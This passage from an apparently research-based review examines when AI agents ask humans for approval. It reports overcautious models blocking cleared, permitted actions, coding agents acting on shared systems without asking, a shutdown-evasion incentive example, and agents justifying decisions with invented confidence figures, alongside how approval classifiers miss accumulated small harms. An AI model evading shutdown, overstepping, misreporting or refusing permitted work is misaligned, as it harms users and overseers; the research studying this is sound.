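Even a perfect estimate for each action can miss harm that builds up over many actions. Suppose the office agent may spend up to $5,000 without asking. Every month it renews 300 software licenses at $30 each, and 200 of them belong to people who have left the company. Each renewal is far below the limit, but together the unneeded ones cost $6,000 a month, or $72,000 a year. The same error repeats because the agent doesn't know who has left.

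A running total would help here. With a monthly limit of $5,000 on renewals, the agent would have to ask at the 167th license. But this works only for harms that can be measured in a common unit, and it is hard to say how many annoyed customers equal one lost file. Claude Code's limits of three and twenty are also running counts, but they count blocked actions, so small harms that the classifier allows never make the agent ask, however many there are.

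Splitting a task into small steps causes a related problem. Agents routinely do this with large tasks, without trying to avoid any limit. Suppose an agent is freeing up storage and the rules let it delete any file that has another copy. On Monday it deletes a backup, which is harmless because the original exists. On Thursday it deletes the original, which its records still list as backed up. The data are now lost, although each deletion looked reversible when the agent made it.

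Anthropic deals with part of this by having the classifier treat a chain of commands as one action. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier has to judge what the program does. This covers steps taken together, but the two deletions would still get through unless something updated the record of backups in between. The EU's highest court faced a similar question in a 2023 case where one company calculated credit scores and others used them to make decisions. Rijo explains that, under the ruling, the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord "draws strongly" on it. Dividing the work between two companies therefore doesn't take it outside Article 22.

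An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect. Anthropic's examples include agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one, or somebody else's branch of the code for their own. In another example, adapted from its incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster, which might have been a colleague's. The agent's confidence and its estimate of the damage both depended on the same guess, so neither could reveal an error in the other. One precaution is to treat anything unfamiliar as belonging to somebody else. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats only the project the user is working in as trusted, which causes more needless blocks until the user lists the other systems that are safe.

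#### Harm from waiting

Stakes rules usually count the damage from acting and treat waiting as safe, but delaying the payroll can also do harm. With $500 to lose and asking priced at $5, the agent needed 99% confidence to pay without asking. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the manager can't answer before payday, and that paying everyone late would do $10,000 worth of harm. The expected cost of asking rises to $5 + 0.02 × $10,000, or $205, and the required confidence falls to 1 − 205/500, or 59%.

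AWS warns that an approval process without a time limit can stall an agent indefinitely when no reviewer is available. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. For the unused database, the obvious safe default is to leave it alone. The payroll has no obvious safe default because not paying people also harms them, though repeating last month's payments might be nearly safe.

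#### Questions with obvious answers

A system can also make the opposite mistake and stop for actions that look dangerous but are plainly right. The first pass of Claude Code's classifier, used on its own, would block about one harmless action in twelve. Designers can reduce these interruptions by adding exceptions, such as letting the office's agent run payroll without asking whenever the names and amounts match last month's.

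An exception like this applies a margin rule to one kind of high-stakes action, letting the agent act when past approvals make the answer almost certain. It also has the margin rule's weakness, because an employee who resigned last week would still be on last month's list.

### Asking a mentor when mistakes are permanent

Every measure so far needs some estimate of damage. There is also a line of mathematical work in which the agent never makes one.

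Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that makes T decisions in a row. At each one it observes the situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe, by which they mean any harm that nobody can repair. The chance of getting through all the decisions is

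μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks matter a great deal because the chances of safety multiply across decisions. If each decision is 99.9% safe, the chance that a thousand are all safe is only 37%.

The agent never observes these probabilities and can't learn them by trial and error, because a trial could cause a catastrophe. It learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

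This is much stricter than the usual standard in learning theory, which only requires the average error per decision to approach zero. If the average error falls as 1/√T, the total error still grows as √T and reaches 100 after 10,000 decisions. That is acceptable for an agent that recommends films, but not for one that can cause permanent harm.

#### Why small risks defeat an agent that rarely asks

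The agent needs some way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization: advice that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the mentor's policy π gives the action π(x′) in situation x′, then using that action in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a limited amount:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

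L is a constant, and a small L means that advice carries over well.

This isn't enough by itself. They prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking for help approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action. Learning the right action in one section doesn't help the agent in any other, so it has to guess wherever it has never asked.

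Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions. It guesses in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. A wrong action carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. But the agent takes about 450,000 such actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000. Under a stakes rule that ignored risks below one in 10,000, the agent would have asked no questions. The unused licenses posed the same problem, but with money at stake instead of permanent harm.

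#### When asking works

The result changes if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. Formally, the mentor's policy must belong to a family of policies that has limited complexity and that the agent knows. In some cases, the conditions also limit how precisely an adversary can choose the situations. Roughly, if a standard algorithm could learn the mentor's policy when no mistake is catastrophic, an agent that can ask for help can learn it even when some mistakes are.

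The method combines a standard learning algorithm with a similarity test. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions. Before the agent acts on a prediction, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended that same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The number of mistakes may keep growing, but the danger of each shrinks fast enough for the total danger to approach zero.

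An agent using this method asks because a situation is unfamiliar, not because of a preference margin or an estimate of damage. It would soon stop asking about an ordinary payroll but would ask before deleting a database for the first time.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect the situations they face later, and which have to do useful work as well as avoid disaster. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so without help the agent can only guess. The paper proves that with a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches at least the mentor's while the fraction of the time it asks for help approaches zero, even if nobody ever resets it to a safe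 starting point. It also gives a version of the safety guarantee that adds up irreversible damage instead of multiplying chances of survival, which suits many small permanent harms better than one disaster.

The guarantees can be very slow to take effect. If n numbers describe each situation, the 2025 limits on the agent's extra risk and on its share of questions both shrink roughly as

T^(−1/(2n+2))

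Halving the limit on questions takes 16 times as many decisions with one number and about four million times as many with ten. An agent might do better in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee that an office will see fewer questions within a working lifetime.

The similarity assumption is also hard to satisfy. Two databases may have the same size, age and date of last use even though only one feeds the tax job. If the agent doesn't record which programs read from a database, it will treat the one that feeds the tax job as familiar once the mentor has approved deleting the other. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They answer that a good description of the situation would then place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart, which is correct but requires somebody to know about the jump already. They also show that without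 local generalization the problem is impossible even when the mentor's policy is simple.

The mentor in this theory always answers and follows a fixed policy. The agent's record is good only in comparison with the mentor's, so if the mentor is a manager who approves everything, the agent will learn to be just as careless.

### Harms without a price

The calculations in the earlier sections priced every harm in dollars. That seems wrong for some harms, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that even a very high price would not be enough.

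Benavoli and colleagues' main example is an instruction to shut down. Suppose obeying it is worth 1,000 points to a robot and each finished task is worth 1. A robot with 1,001 tasks left gets more points by evading the shutdown. If obedience is worth a million points, the robot still gets more by evading shutdown when it has more than a million tasks left. They therefore propose lexical priority, in which the robot compares its options on obedience first and considers the tasks only to break ties, so no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction. They suggest that the same method could rank a developer's instructions above a user's.

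The usual objection to absolute priority is that it would stop all action, because almost everything an agent does carries a tiny risk of terrible harm. Ordering printer paper puts a delivery van on the road, and the van could kill someone. If avoiding deaths has absolute priority over office work, the agent compares its options on that risk first, finds that not ordering is safer, and never considers the need for paper. Letting the agent ask a human instead of refusing doesn't help much, because it would then ask about every paper order.

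The objection is strong against priorities that apply to risks, but weaker against the one Benavoli and colleagues defend. A robot usually knows whether it has been told to shut down. When it hasn't, all its options are equally obedient, so it chooses based on its tasks. Similarly, a rule against deleting a live database without approval doesn't interfere with other work, because hardly any other action would break it. A rule against doing anything that *might* lead to the loss of a database would paralyze the system again.

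One compromise is to ignore risks below some level, such as one in a million. But an agent that takes a million independent actions at that level of risk has a 63% chance of causing the harm at least once. Limiting the agent's total lifetime risk avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the limit. Plaut and colleagues instead require the agent to be about as safe as its mentor, which also avoids demanding zero risk. For example, a manager who orders paper accepts the risk from the van, so the agent may accept it too.

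When a risk comes in degrees, the designer's threshold for asking a human puts a price on the harm, even if the designer never meant to set one. Suppose an agent asks a question that costs $5 whenever the risk of some harm is above one in 10,000, and the answer would always prevent the harm. The designer has then valued the harm at $50,000. If the harm is a death, most people would find that figure far too low. Valuing a life at $10 million would mean asking whenever the risk is above one in two million. No office has the records to measure a risk that small, which is a good practical reason to list the most dangerous actions and have the agent ask about them every time.

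## Do language models weigh their confidence against the cost of error?

Designers can write a threshold for asking a human into the software around an agent, but many let the language model decide when to ask. The model may still behave as though it had a threshold, which researchers can estimate by varying how likely the model is to be right and recording how often it asks.

### Implicit thresholds

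DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this with eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The cases came from records of real human decisions: whether hotel guests kept or canceled their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether online workers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

Each case took two turns. The model first predicted what the human had decided, using a hint of known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. It then saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a human. At this stage the prompt gave no costs for errors or for escalating.

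All eight models escalated less as the hint became more accurate, but some escalated far more than others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and calculated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. They call this the implicit threshold. By Chow's rule, each threshold suits one particular cost ratio, which the last column gives:

| Model | Implicit threshold | How many times worse than a question an error must be to justify it |
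|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no ratio is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no ratio is high enough |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right.

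Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious. If a company switched its office agent from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini and changed nothing else, the agent would treat an error as about twice as bad as asking a question, instead of eleven times as bad.

The single number does not show how strongly a model responds to accuracy. A model that escalates 52% of its least certain cases and 48% of its most certain ones also has an implicit threshold, though it barely distinguishes between the two groups. Several of the measured curves also rose and fell instead of sloping steadily.

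### Overconfidence

The researchers then removed the hint, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. Suppose a model escalates 30% of loan cases when told it is 90% accurate, and also 30% when there is no hint. Without the hint, it is behaving as if it were 90% accurate. If its predictions are right only 75% of the time, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average true accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but an operator who checked only the average would miss that it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on toxic comments.

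Overconfident models didn't always escalate least. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate but was among the quickest to escalate. An operator therefore has to measure both a model's escalation threshold and its self-estimate.

The method infers a model's self-estimate from its behavior and assumes that removing the hint changes nothing else. If reading any percentage makes a model more cautious, some of the apparent overconfidence comes from the prompt.

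On a fifth dataset, of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of the time. The models in the kidney study, by contrast, almost never chose to flip a coin. Models may be more likely to hand a moral choice to a person than to leave it to chance.

### Stating the cost

In the next test, the prompt stated that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. The right policy is then to escalate whenever accuracy is below 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju counted how often two models did the right thing, with and without the cost statement and with and without extra reasoning before the answer:

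| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither reasoning nor being told the cost of error helped much without the other. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful cases. It seems to have needed reasoning to calculate when to escalate, and that calculation required the cost.

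They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. If the hint is 91% accurate and the ratio is 4, the expected loss from acting is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, which is less than 1, so the model should act. After this training, the model made the right choice in essentially every case, including at ratios from 2 to 50 and on the film ratings, which were left out of the training.

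Without the hint, the fine-tuned model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates its ability, because a model that assumed 80% every time would often be right without looking at the case. It would always act at a ratio of 2 and always ask at a ratio of 8 or more. At a ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters, the fine-tuned model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, little better than chance.

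So a small model can learn the calculation from examples, but the calculation doesn't tell the model how accurate it is. The training didn't try to teach the model to estimate its own accuracy, so a model might still be able to learn this. The result does show that an agent can explain its decision with correct arithmetic based on a made-up estimate of its accuracy.

### Thresholds in the prompt

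Other researchers have put the penalty or the threshold directly into the prompt and let models answer or abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, models including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 still answered nearly every question.

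The models' stated confidence was still somewhat useful. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to it outside the model, every model's score improved. GPT-5-mini's average at high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, but this was still below the 0 it would have scored by abstaining from every question, because its stated confidence was too high.

One explanation is that models don't treat abstaining as a normal reply. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models. The models abstained on 20% of questions when the prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. They abstained on 91% when Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with that line in place changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

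A model that already abstains 91% of the time has little room to abstain more, but models with much lower abstention rates barely changed either. Offering them the option to abstain changed their behavior far more than the threshold did. If a developer adds a line permitting questions and the agent then asks more of them, the permission alone could explain the increase, so it doesn't show that the agent is weighing risk.

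Moon also told the models the probability that their own answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. The 12 versions still hardly responded to the threshold. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold increased their abstentions by only about 3 points. The same gap appeared when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint.

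Applying the threshold outside the model does not fully solve the problem. In Moon's tests, it worked better than the "I abstain" line at a 50% threshold when the confidence scores had been calibrated on the same kind of questions. At a 75% threshold, it did worse than that line when the scores had been calibrated on one trivia collection and used on another.

#### Newer models

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including several from 2026, on 15,000 questions. Half had answers, and half called for a refusal because, for example, information was missing. Errors carried different penalties, which language models set by comparing how harmful different mistakes would be. Their ranking correlated with a ranking by 25 people at 0.71.

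GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, more than any other model, but refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and refused 92% of the questions it should have refused. With penalties included, Gemini scored 0.82 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73. More reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on answerable questions from 61% to 77%, but cut its correct refusals from 79% to 63%.

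Lei and colleagues also told four models to consider the potential risk before answering. For three of them, a simple hint about refusing worked better, which fits Moon's finding that models respond more to the option to refuse than to the stakes.

### Models that hold back too often

The tests so far mostly detect models answering when they shouldn't. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) asked models to approve or stop another agent's workplace actions and found the opposite error, with models stopping actions that should have gone ahead. The model reads a request, a proposed action such as a payment, and the available evidence. It can then continue, show progress, ask for clarification, request approval or escalate. The score depends only on whether the action goes ahead.

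Under the instruction, the model should ask only when an action is "materially risky". The listed risks include low confidence and conflicting evidence, as well as actions that are external, destructive, costly or hard to reverse. This is another "or" rule, because either doubt or potential damage is enough reason to ask.

The benchmark has 106 scenarios. The model should allow the action in 56 of them and stop it in 50. Serdar and Mertayak tested models available by June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, some at two levels of reasoning. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning level, the models stopped 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed (471 cases) and allowed 1.0% of those they should have stopped (15 cases). The wrong approvals did more harm in total than the needless stops only if each approval was more than 31 times as bad as a stop, which is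 plausible for a deleted database but not for a misfiled invoice.

Many needless stops came in cases where somebody had already dealt with the risk. In one scenario, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 set-ups stopped it. In a companion scenario, the agent is about to send one notice, and signed checks confirm the debt, the legal basis and the procedure. Twenty-four of the 30 stopped that too. All 30 also stopped a credit-limit increase that had passed its fairness checks.

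The instruction may partly explain the imbalance. A debt notice goes outside the company and is costly to the person who receives it, so a model that took the list literally would stop it however good the evidence was. The instruction tells the model to continue with actions that are internal, reversible and free, but doesn't cover risky actions that someone has cleared. Serdar and Mertayak didn't test other wordings. When they rescored the results using the majority view of three human raters, the imbalance grew to 41.1% against 0.36%.

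Reasoning had mixed effects here as well. It raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy from 58.5% to 76.4% but lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 90.6% to 80.8%.

### Coding agents that assume

Agents in the middle of a job tend to err the other way. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code. They varied how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely the user named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek-v4 and could act without approval.

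The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect shared or live systems. They asked more often when the target was unclear, but not nearly often enough. Of the actions they took, 68% were right and went no further than necessary when the instruction named the exact target, compared with 9% when it gave the vaguest description.

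Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while danger alone doesn't give it one. In Pochampally's terms, these agents sometimes ask for a fact but seldom ask for permission. This is a serious weakness in an agent that has to decide by itself when the stakes require asking a human.

Newer models can respond much more to stakes. Pochampally found that raising the stakes reduced how often models acted by 0 to 65 percentage points. On a cleaner subset of the scenario pairs, the drop was 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 76 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. Even so, Sonnet 5 acted in 36.5% of the scenarios where the human annotators would have intervened, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 54.8%. Both held back in about 20% of the scenarios where most annotators would have acted.

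The contrast with *SteerBench-Work* is probably due partly to the model's role. An agent with a task to finish has a reason to continue that a model whose only job is to approve or stop actions does not.

An agent that carries on may also notice a problem too late. In an example from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks agents to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some cancel the flight before finding that no suitable seat exists, and only then report the problem, leaving the user without a flight. The study used pairs of nearly identical tasks, one safe to carry out and one not. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, compared with at most 25% for acting at random.

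#### Which questions are worth asking

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the questions models ask during programming tasks with known gaps in the instructions. GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the questions it needed to, though 59% of the questions it did ask were useful. Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent to check whether the first should ask before it proceeds. This method raised the share of needed questions asked to 20%, but only 34% of its questions were useful.

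Fang and colleagues had more success by testing whether the answer to a question would change the program's behavior. For each possible question, their system generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs consistently give different results. With GPT-5.5, the system found 37% of the needed questions, and 50% of its questions were useful. This roughly estimates what an answer is worth, though it checks only whether the behavior would change, not how much the change matters. It also requires six programs per question, and an equivalent would be hard to create when the action is a payment.

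### Giving agents a way to ask

The software around a model affects how often it asks. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software, but in 10.5% in another program, OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. They suspect that the Codex software makes asking an obvious option.

A dedicated tool for escalating can also save work. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents given faults they couldn't fix usually found the evidence for this early but kept trying. With a tool for handing the problem to a human, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made about 2 to 4 further attempts instead of 10 or 11. The risk is that agents with such a tool also hand over faults they could have fixed.

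Permission to ask also leads to needless questions. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), a study of an engineering agent, permission to ask corrected all six of the agent's remaining misreadings but led to 45 questions about tasks whose instructions were complete. The researchers then limited questions to details the agent had marked as assumed. This stopped the needless questions but also some useful ones, because the agent didn't ask about the assumptions it had marked.

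### Training agents to ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could get these facts by asking a simulated human. With all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask, it solved 39%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. In many of its failures, Claude wrote that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, so recognizing its doubt was not enough to make it ask.

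Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning. The model earned 0.3 points for a question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for a useless one, and got a bonus based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also helped with the other. The size of the gain is uncertain because each field had only 30 test tasks.

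Leaving out the bonus, those points make a question worth asking whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being useful, since 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. This threshold is the same whether a wrong guess would spoil a report or delete a database. This kind of training can teach an agent to notice what it doesn't know, but the reward doesn't teach it to be more careful when more is at stake.

Moon tried to train a 7-billion-parameter model to weigh its confidence against the cost of error, by teaching it when to answer at confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, an untrained and more lenient threshold at which it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply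 to a few words", the share it answered at the 75% threshold rose from 5% to 93%.

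## What happens to reviewers who are asked too often?

An agent's question helps only if the person who receives it thinks before answering, however the agent decides when to ask. People who get many requests often stop doing that. Researchers who study hospitals call this alert fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to warnings or requests as they receive more of them, most of them needless. Despite the name, people also approve bad requests for reasons that have little to do with being tired.

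Suppose the agent asks the office manager to approve deleting the unused database, and the manager clicks "approve" even though the request mentions the yearly tax job. The manager may have seen so many similar boxes that this one no longer registers, which psychologists call habituation. Or the manager may have learned that the agent's requests are nearly always fine and decided that reading them wastes time. This distrust is reasonable when a source keeps raising false alarms. Or the manager may read the request and still overlook the tax job, because people are bad at spotting things they rarely find.

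The remedy depends on the cause. Making requests less often or changing how they look should reduce habituation, even if the requests are no more useful than before, but distrust should ease only if a larger share of them turn out to need attention.

### When skipping requests makes sense

A reviewer who approves requests without reading them may be making the same calculation as an agent that doesn't ask. At $5 for five minutes of the manager's time, reading a request for 30 seconds costs $0.50. If one request in a thousand is wrong and the mistake would cost $500, reading prevents $0.50 of damage per request on average, so the manager breaks even. If only one in five thousand is wrong, the manager does better by approving everything unread.

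If the possible loss is $200,000, reading is worthwhile whenever more than one request in 400,000 is wrong. But a request to delete a database can look much like a request to delete a draft until somebody reads it. A reviewer who approves requests without reading them, which is sensible on average, can therefore approve the one that causes a serious loss.

Some hospital staff describe this kind of distrust. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, quotes a clinician who found the alerts useless: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". That clinician wasn't worn out, but would probably not have acted on a correct alert either. Alarms on patient monitors can have a similar result. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which reported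 mostly negative effects. In some cases, staff turned the alarms off or avoided them because nurses hadn't been able to keep up with them before.

### Missing what is rarely there

Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target and varied how often it was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half the searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with letters, road hazards, luggage X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and calls the effect stubborn.

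Such rarity is normal in practice. Screening finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. That article also contrasts screening with older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for brief signals. A radiologist can look at an image for as long as they like, and a permission request likewise usually stays on the screen until the person answers.

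The main cause seems to be that people demand stronger evidence before calling something a target when targets become rare, not that they see less well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, describes this as a consistent finding of earlier research. As a result, people miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms.

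A standard model shows why this shift can be sensible. Suppose each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger that can be placed on a scale. Impressions of harmless requests follow a normal curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and impressions of dangerous ones follow the same curve centered on 3. The reviewer blocks every request above some cut-off. If a share π of the requests is dangerous and the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best cut-off is

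x = 1.5 + ln((1 − π) / π) / 3

For 1,000 requests, this gives:

| Dangerous requests | Best cut-off | Share of dangerous requests missed | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.50 | 7% | 467 | 33 |
| 100 | 2.23 | 22% | 78 | 12 |
| 10 | 3.03 | 51% | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3.80 | 79% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones in every row. With ten dangerous requests in 1,000, keeping the cut-off at 1.5 would catch nine of them but also block 66 harmless ones. Someone who counts every mistake equally is right to raise the cut-off, even though this lets half the dangerous requests through.

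In this model, a reviewer who missed 30% of targets at a prevalence of 1%, as Wolfe's participants did, would be treating a miss as about five times as bad as a false alarm. Someone guarding a database should treat it as far worse. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best cut-off when ten requests in 1,000 are dangerous goes back to 1.5. The reviewer's cut-off should therefore depend on the stakes, just as the agent's threshold for asking does.

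People make this adjustment only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did, but when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Telling the office manager that deletions are important may help, but probably not enough if nearly all deletions are fine.

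#### Feedback and wandering attention

The effect is less certain to carry over to approving an agent's requests, because approvers often never find out whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they received feedback on their answers. An office manager who approves a hundred requests and hears of no trouble may treat the silence as feedback, but participants in those experiments did not have to interpret silence.

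Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found the rare-target effect without giving any feedback. Their 60 participants each looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had just been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect.

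If that is right, people miss rare targets partly because looking for them is boring, and breaks or more varied work might help. But the researchers measured mind wandering and didn't control it. Some participants may have cared less about the task, and so let their minds wander more and missed more targets.

### Prescribing alerts

Much of the research on alert fatigue concerns software that warns doctors about prescriptions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of warnings about interacting drugs, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%.

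A doctor who overrides an alert may know about the interaction and plan to watch the patient, so these figures don't mean that four in five dangerous prescriptions get through. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons for an override. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the rate of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the studies support almost opposite conclusions about how much harm overrides do. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

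An override rate alone also can't show that attention has declined. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one explained how it measured alert fatigue, which it did by counting alerts. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which requires someone to judge which responses were appropriate.

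#### Repeats, volume and workload

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested possible causes of alert fatigue separately. It used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centers in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or a cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about one in five. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, too few to show much about what affects acceptance.

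The chance that a clinician accepted a given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. Having more patients or more visits made no measurable difference to the share of reminders a clinician accepted.

Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. In an earlier study that they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation may therefore depend on the kind of alert, and the New York data give little support to the idea that overworked doctors simply respond less as they get used to alerts.

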